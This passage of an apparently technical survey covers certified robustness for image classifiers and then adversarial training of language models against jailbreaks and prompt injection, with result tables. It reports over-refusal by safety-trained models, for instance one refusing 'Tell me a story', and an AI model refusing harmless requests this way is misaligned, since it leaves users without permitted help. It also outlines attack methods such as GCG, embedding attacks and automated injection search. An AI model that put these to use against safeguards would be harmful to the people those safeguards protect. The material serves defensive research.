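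The table compares their results with those of Xiao and colleagues, who combined PGD training with the penalty on units that could switch.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD with penalty | 97.33 | 92.05 | 80.68 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 98.34 | 93.88 | 91.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | PGD with penalty | 40.45 | 26.78 | 20.27 |
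| CIFAR-10, 8 | IBP | 49.49 | 34.77 | 32.04 |

On MNIST, the verified error rate, the share of images without a proof of robustness, fell from 19.32% for Xiao and colleagues to 8.05% for Gowal and colleagues, who used IBP. Both groups used the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues and counted unresolved images as errors. Xiao and colleagues allowed the solver two minutes per image, while Gowal and colleagues allowed ten and then tried a simpler linear program if it ran out of time. The extra time explains little of the improvement, because the IBP bounds gave a verified error rate of 8.21% without a solver.

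IBP training raised accuracy under PGD by less than two points and certified accuracy by more than 11, so it mainly made robustness easier to prove.

Attacks have reduced the accuracy of the PGD-trained network in the MNIST challenge to 88.00%, which is below the certified accuracy of 91.95%. No future attack at ε = 0.3 can reverse that ranking on the test set. But Gowal and colleagues trained their network at ε = 0.4, a harder setting than the 0.3 at which they tested it. They also trained a network with PGD at 0.4, and it kept 96.27% accuracy under PGD at 0.3. That network's true robustness is unknown, since PGD is an unreliable test on MNIST.

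The results on CIFAR-10 were much worse, with a verified error rate of 67.96%. The IBP network misclassified half of the unchanged test images, while the MIT group's PGD-trained network classified 87.14% correctly. Under PGD, the IBP network had 34.77% accuracy, compared with 24.05% for Gowal and colleagues' own PGD-trained network. But their PGD-trained network was far weaker than the MIT group's, which had 47.04% accuracy under 20-step PGD. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, IBP reached 6.13% certified accuracy at ε = 1.

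### Combining PGD with bounds

Training on tighter bounds usually gives worse results than training on the looser bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP). Researchers attribute this to the training loss, which becomes less smooth and harder to minimise as the bounds get tighter.

The most successful recent methods combine the IBP bound with PGD, as De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

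(1 − α) · (loss at the PGD example) + α · (IBP bound on the loss)

In the two-unit example, α = 0.5 gives a training loss of 0.649, halfway between 0.554 and 0.744. Another method, SABR, applies IBP only to a small box around an adversarial example, which keeps the intervals narrow.

These combined losses can be lower than the true worst loss, so a low value doesn't prove robustness. A verifier has to do that after training. Modern verifiers combine fast bounds with a search that divides the problem into cases, such as whether a particular ReLU unit is on or off.

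De Palma's own method also uses a PGD-trained network as a "teacher", and trains a second network to produce similar internal values while keeping its IBP bounds tight. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, instead train the second network to give an adversarial example the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original image. The table compares the teachers with the certified networks, which have the same seven-layer design. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

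| Dataset and ε | Teacher, clean (%) | Teacher, AutoAttack (%) | Certified network, clean (%) | Certified network, AutoAttack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 98.97 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
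| TinyImageNet, 1 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the certified accuracy is slightly higher than the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack, so the certified network is definitely more robust. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, certified accuracy is only six points below the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack, but the certified network's clean accuracy is 20 points below the teacher's.

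Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. With only ten images, the result is also consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. Still, verification remains impractical for PGD-trained networks of this size.

Combining PGD with bounds has helped most at small budgets. With well-chosen settings, plain IBP reaches 55.99% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, nine points below the method of Melis and colleagues, and 35.28% at ε = 8, half a point below it. Much of the progress since 2018 at the larger budget therefore came from training IBP better.

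Differences of half a point are also hard to interpret, because results depend on the set-up. De Palma reported 64.60% certified accuracy at ε = 2, but Melis and colleagues obtained 59.80% when they ran the same method with their own teacher and settings. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) retrains earlier methods in a single codebase, using their published settings, to check that its gains don't come from differences in code.

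The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 is 40.39%, achieved by SortNet, a 2022 design without ReLU units. No output of this network can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If the correct class leads every other class by more than 2ε, no perturbation of at most ε can change the prediction, so the proof requires no search. SortNet's clean accuracy is 54.84%, and it does worse than the best ReLU networks at ε = 2.

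The best CIFAR-10 networks have about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8, but they are much larger than SortNet and were trained on millions of generated images. The difference of about 35 points between them and SortNet therefore overstates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing doesn't require bounds on a network's internal values, so it can certify networks that are too large for exact verification. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the network gives that answer with probability at least p, then no change shorter than

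R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

in Euclidean distance can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, for example, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The true value of p is unknown, so the method estimates a lower bound for it from random samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image to choose the answer and 10,000 more to estimate p, with a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. If the bound is below 0.5, the classifier abstains. The certificate is therefore statistical and applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the network's answer on a single image.

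Smoothing works best for changes limited by Euclidean distance. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is about 0.9993, which gives R = 0.80 when σ is 0.25. But changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so the certificate covers the ℓ∞ ball only up to about ε = 3.7/255. More noise can extend the radius, but it makes the images harder to classify.

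Another drawback is that certification takes thousands of forward passes per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to make it faster, and includes tests on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer.

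## Does min-max training work for language models?

Mądry and colleagues justified their focus on first-order attacks by pointing to deep-learning practice in 2017. Language models are a test of how widely that argument applies. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector called an embedding. From these vectors it computes a probability for every possible next token, and it writes its answer one token at a time. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers call an input that gets a harmful answer anyway a jailbreak.

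### What changes from images to text

The ℓ∞ ball was a useful perturbation set for images because small pixel changes rarely alter what an image shows. Text has no equivalent, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original.

The attacker also has less reason to preserve the prompt's meaning. An image's correct label depends on what it shows, so a classifier that changes its label when a cat is turned into a dog has made no error, whereas a harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a move from label invariance, where small changes must not alter the answer, to output safety, where the model must never give certain answers. Researchers therefore usually let the attacker write any text.

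Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these differences make robustness harder to define, achieve and measure. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so another language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded, and its mistakes affect the result. They also argue that harmful information can take so many forms that it is hard to define or test whether a model never provides it. This is their reply to the view that refusal is the easier problem because the model only has to avoid certain answers.

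Gradients are less useful too, because an attacker can't move a token a small distance. Suppose each embedding is a single number e, and the attacker wants to raise f(e) = e − e²/2. At e = 0 the slope is positive, and f reaches its peak of 0.5 at e = 1. But if the nearest token in that direction has the embedding 3, switching to it lowers f from 0 to −1.5.

### An objective for refusal

For a harmful request x, let r be a refusal and h a harmful answer. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use the objective

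min over θ of E[ −log p(r | x + δ*) + log p(h | x + δ*) ] + E[ −log p(a | q) ]

where δ* is the change in S that makes log p(h | x + δ) largest. The first term, the "toward" loss, rewards the refusal, and the "away" loss penalises the harmful answer. The last term is the utility loss, which trains the model to give good answers a to ordinary questions q. Without it, a model can minimise the other two by refusing everything.

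The away loss alone is a min-max problem in the strict sense, because the defender lowers exactly what the attacker raises. The toward loss differs because the change that most encourages the harmful answer may not be the one that most discourages the refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues considered running a separate attack for the toward loss but left this to future work because of the extra computation. The away loss has no lower limit, so cutting the probability of a harmful answer from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ reduces the loss by 23, even though the answer was already practically impossible. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs to both losses.

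The main versions of the method differ in the perturbation set:

| What the attack changes | Perturbation set S |
|---|---|
| Text | All sequences of a fixed number of tokens added to the prompt |
| Embeddings | A Euclidean ball around the embedding of each prompt token |
| Hidden activations | A Euclidean ball around the model's internal values for the prompt, at chosen layers |

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 added positions, the text version of S has about 10⁹⁰ members. The other two versions are continuous, so PGD can search them.

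### Training on changes to embeddings

Researchers had tried PGD training on the embeddings of text classifiers with limited success, and some thought this was because changes to embeddings don't resemble real attacks on text. In the film-review experiments of *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, this training raised accuracy under four text attacks by only two to six percentage points.

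Xhonneux and colleagues applied min-max training to refusal in a method called continuous adversarial training (CAT). For each harmful request, the attack takes ten gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely, while keeping the change to each token's embedding within 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. The model then trains on the altered embeddings.

R2D2, a method that predates CAT, searches over text during training. It needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to produce one adversarial example, while CAT needs ten of each. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT. Over a whole training run, the saving with CAT was at least 299-fold.

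CAT also gave better protection against some attacks not used in training. One text attack, in which a language model rewrites the prompt, succeeded on 40% of requests against an R2D2 model and 10% against a CAT version of a similar model. In a related experiment, the same kind of training without the attack did not produce any robustness, so the inner maximisation was essential. Training with one attack step worked about as well as training with ten.

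A second version, CAPO, replaces the utility data with a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Phi-3-mini, a small model trained this way, withstood every attack in the main tests. But those tests covered only 40 requests, so the result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 7% for each attack.

In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) give more weight to harder adversarial examples by also training against the worst case among data distributions close to the training set.

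### Training on changes to hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack further inside the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a part that turns text into activations and a part that turns activations into an answer, then used PGD to change the activations passed between them. They expected this to remove harmful behaviour more thoroughly because later layers represent more abstract features than the input does.

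The attack changes the activations at four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the Euclidean norm of the change at each layer, and only at the prompt's token positions. It pushes the model toward a specific harmful answer. Training against an untargeted attack, which only steers the model away from the right answer, protected similarly well against some text attacks and much less well against others.

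The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. GCG is an attack that uses gradients to choose tokens, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | GCG success (%) | Highest success of six attacks (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.7 | 48.8 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training | 3.9 | 14.3 | 63.9 |
| With attacks on embeddings and activations | 0.9 | 6.8 | 61.3 |

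Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the improvement. The last row combines two kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how much attacking the activations contributed. The success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes counted by their automatic judge were false positives. On an older model, the combined method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

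### The effect on usefulness

An MMLU score is weak evidence of how a model behaves in conversation. Xhonneux and colleagues note that such tests usually leave out the formatting that marks a chat, so a model that refuses most user requests can still score well. The R2D2 model refused even "Tell me a story", because it had partly learned to react to the phrasing of the harmful training requests. CAT models refused far fewer harmless requests than R2D2.

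Later tests showed larger losses. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) trained six models with CAT and measured how often a judge preferred the models' answers to those of an older reference model.

| Model | GCG success, before and after CAT (%) | Win rate, before and after CAT (%) | Win rate with Fu and Wang's method (%) |
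|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 | 76.9 / 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 | 91.0 / 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 | 86.0 / 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 | 64.0 / 41.8 | 40.4 |

CAT made every model harder to attack but less useful, and Mistral-7B lost most of its value as an assistant. Fu and Wang's own method adds a penalty on uneven singular values of the embedding matrix. These values measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The method helped Vicuna and Mistral greatly but made Llama-3.1 worse. The penalty may not explain the gains, because the method also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of the weight it has in CAT, and changing the penalty's strength had little effect.

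### Does robustness in embedding space carry over to text?

The min-max objective does not guarantee that adversarial training works for language models. If the perturbation set contains only changes to the existing embeddings, it excludes attacks that add tokens, however large ε is, because those attacks make the prompt longer.

Xhonneux and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated the correlation from only four models, all versions of Gemma.

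Fu and Wang gave the first theoretical explanation. They studied a simplified, linear transformer that predicts a number from N examples in its prompt. After training on embedding changes of up to ε, its error when an attacker alters M of the examples by up to ρ is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σₘᵢₙ⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant, where σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix. A larger ε lowers this bound if the embedding matrix stays the same. But doubling ε and all the singular values leaves the fraction unchanged, so a model could cancel the benefit by enlarging its embeddings. The theorem also limits the size of the attacker's changes, which has no clear equivalent for text.

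The 2026 experiments of Hu and colleagues show the limits of this transfer. They tested versions of Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests, using GCG and four gradient-free attacks. *MixAT* (2025) is a method that trains on both text and embedding attacks because training on either alone generalises poorly. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered in a test for excessive refusal.

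| Training | GCG success (%) | Best gradient-free attack (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 99 | 66.0 |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 4 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Activations | 9 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Text and embeddings (*MixAT*) | 4 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Generated prompts and embeddings | 8 | 32 | 46.4 |

Training on embeddings or activations protected the model well against GCG but hardly at all against the best gradient-free attack. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training data. PGD finds the worst change near each training prompt, but a small set of prompts covers little of what people can write. Image classifiers had a similar problem, and training on generated images helped there too.

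Their remedy is to use a diffusion language model to generate many new prompts for each harmful answer, then run CAT on those prompts. This reduced the share of requests on which any attack succeeded from 88% to 36%, and from 93% to 18% on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. In a separate test, generating 16 prompts per harmful behaviour instead of one lowered the strongest attack's success rate from 54% to 22%.

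These figures probably overstate the general improvement, because the strongest attack in the tests was generated by the same method as the training prompts, although for different requests. Embedding attacks were still needed in training, because the model trained only on generated prompts failed against another gradient-free attack 88% of the time.

### Training on text attacks again

By October 2026, searching over text during training had become practical for at least one problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is closer to image classification than refusal is, because there is a correct response to preserve, the one the model would have given without the injection.

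*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for the inner maximisation. For each training example, one model proposes eight injections in each of 30 rounds, and another scores the results. The model in training then learns from the best of the 240 attempts. Its loss favours the correct response over the injected one, relative to how likely the original model was to give each response without the injection. Like TRADES, *SecPO* uses clean inputs as the reference for altered ones. Training Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 graphics processors.

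An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, was trained on fixed injections. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 1.8% of the time, but three adaptive attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time on average. SecPO lowered that average to 10.5% without training on any of the three. Its average score on six tests of usefulness was 47.5%, compared with 46.9% for the original model. Adversarial training alone reduced attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and the new loss reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

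Chen and colleagues then trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the injections saved from the first run. The attacks target another model's weights, so this is not min-max training, but it worked about as well. On agent tasks, an attacker with 800 attempts succeeded in 8.8% of 80 cases, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign.

They also tried training against embedding attacks, which take less compute, in six configurations on Llama-3.1-8B with an older loss. Fixed attacks succeeded against these models 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, no improvement on the 1.8% from training on fixed text. One configuration also made the model clearly less useful, lowering its score on a test of advanced knowledge from 46.5% to 25.9%. The security comparison used the same fixed attacks that had made Meta-SecAlign look safe, so it doesn't show how the embedding-trained models would do against adaptive attacks.

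### Is gradient search still the strongest test?

In an image classifier, the gap between 4% and 88% for the CAT model would suggest gradient masking. Here, the gap could instead arise because GCG only adds tokens to a given prompt, while other attacks may replace the whole prompt and so search a larger set, in which case better gradients would not close it.

Rando and colleagues say that token search is so inefficient that it is close to random search, and that human experts now often produce the best attacks. A low success rate for GCG is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even if the attack runs correctly. Chen and colleagues leave gradient attacks out of their main tests because the attacker they assume has no access to the weights. They also think the unreadable text these attacks produce is easy to filter out.

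First-order attacks remain strong when the input is continuous. Xhonneux and colleagues note that embedding attacks succeed more often than text attacks and take far less computation. Embedding attacks are a realistic threat when the attacker can run the model and alter its embeddings directly, but users of a hosted model can normally send only text.
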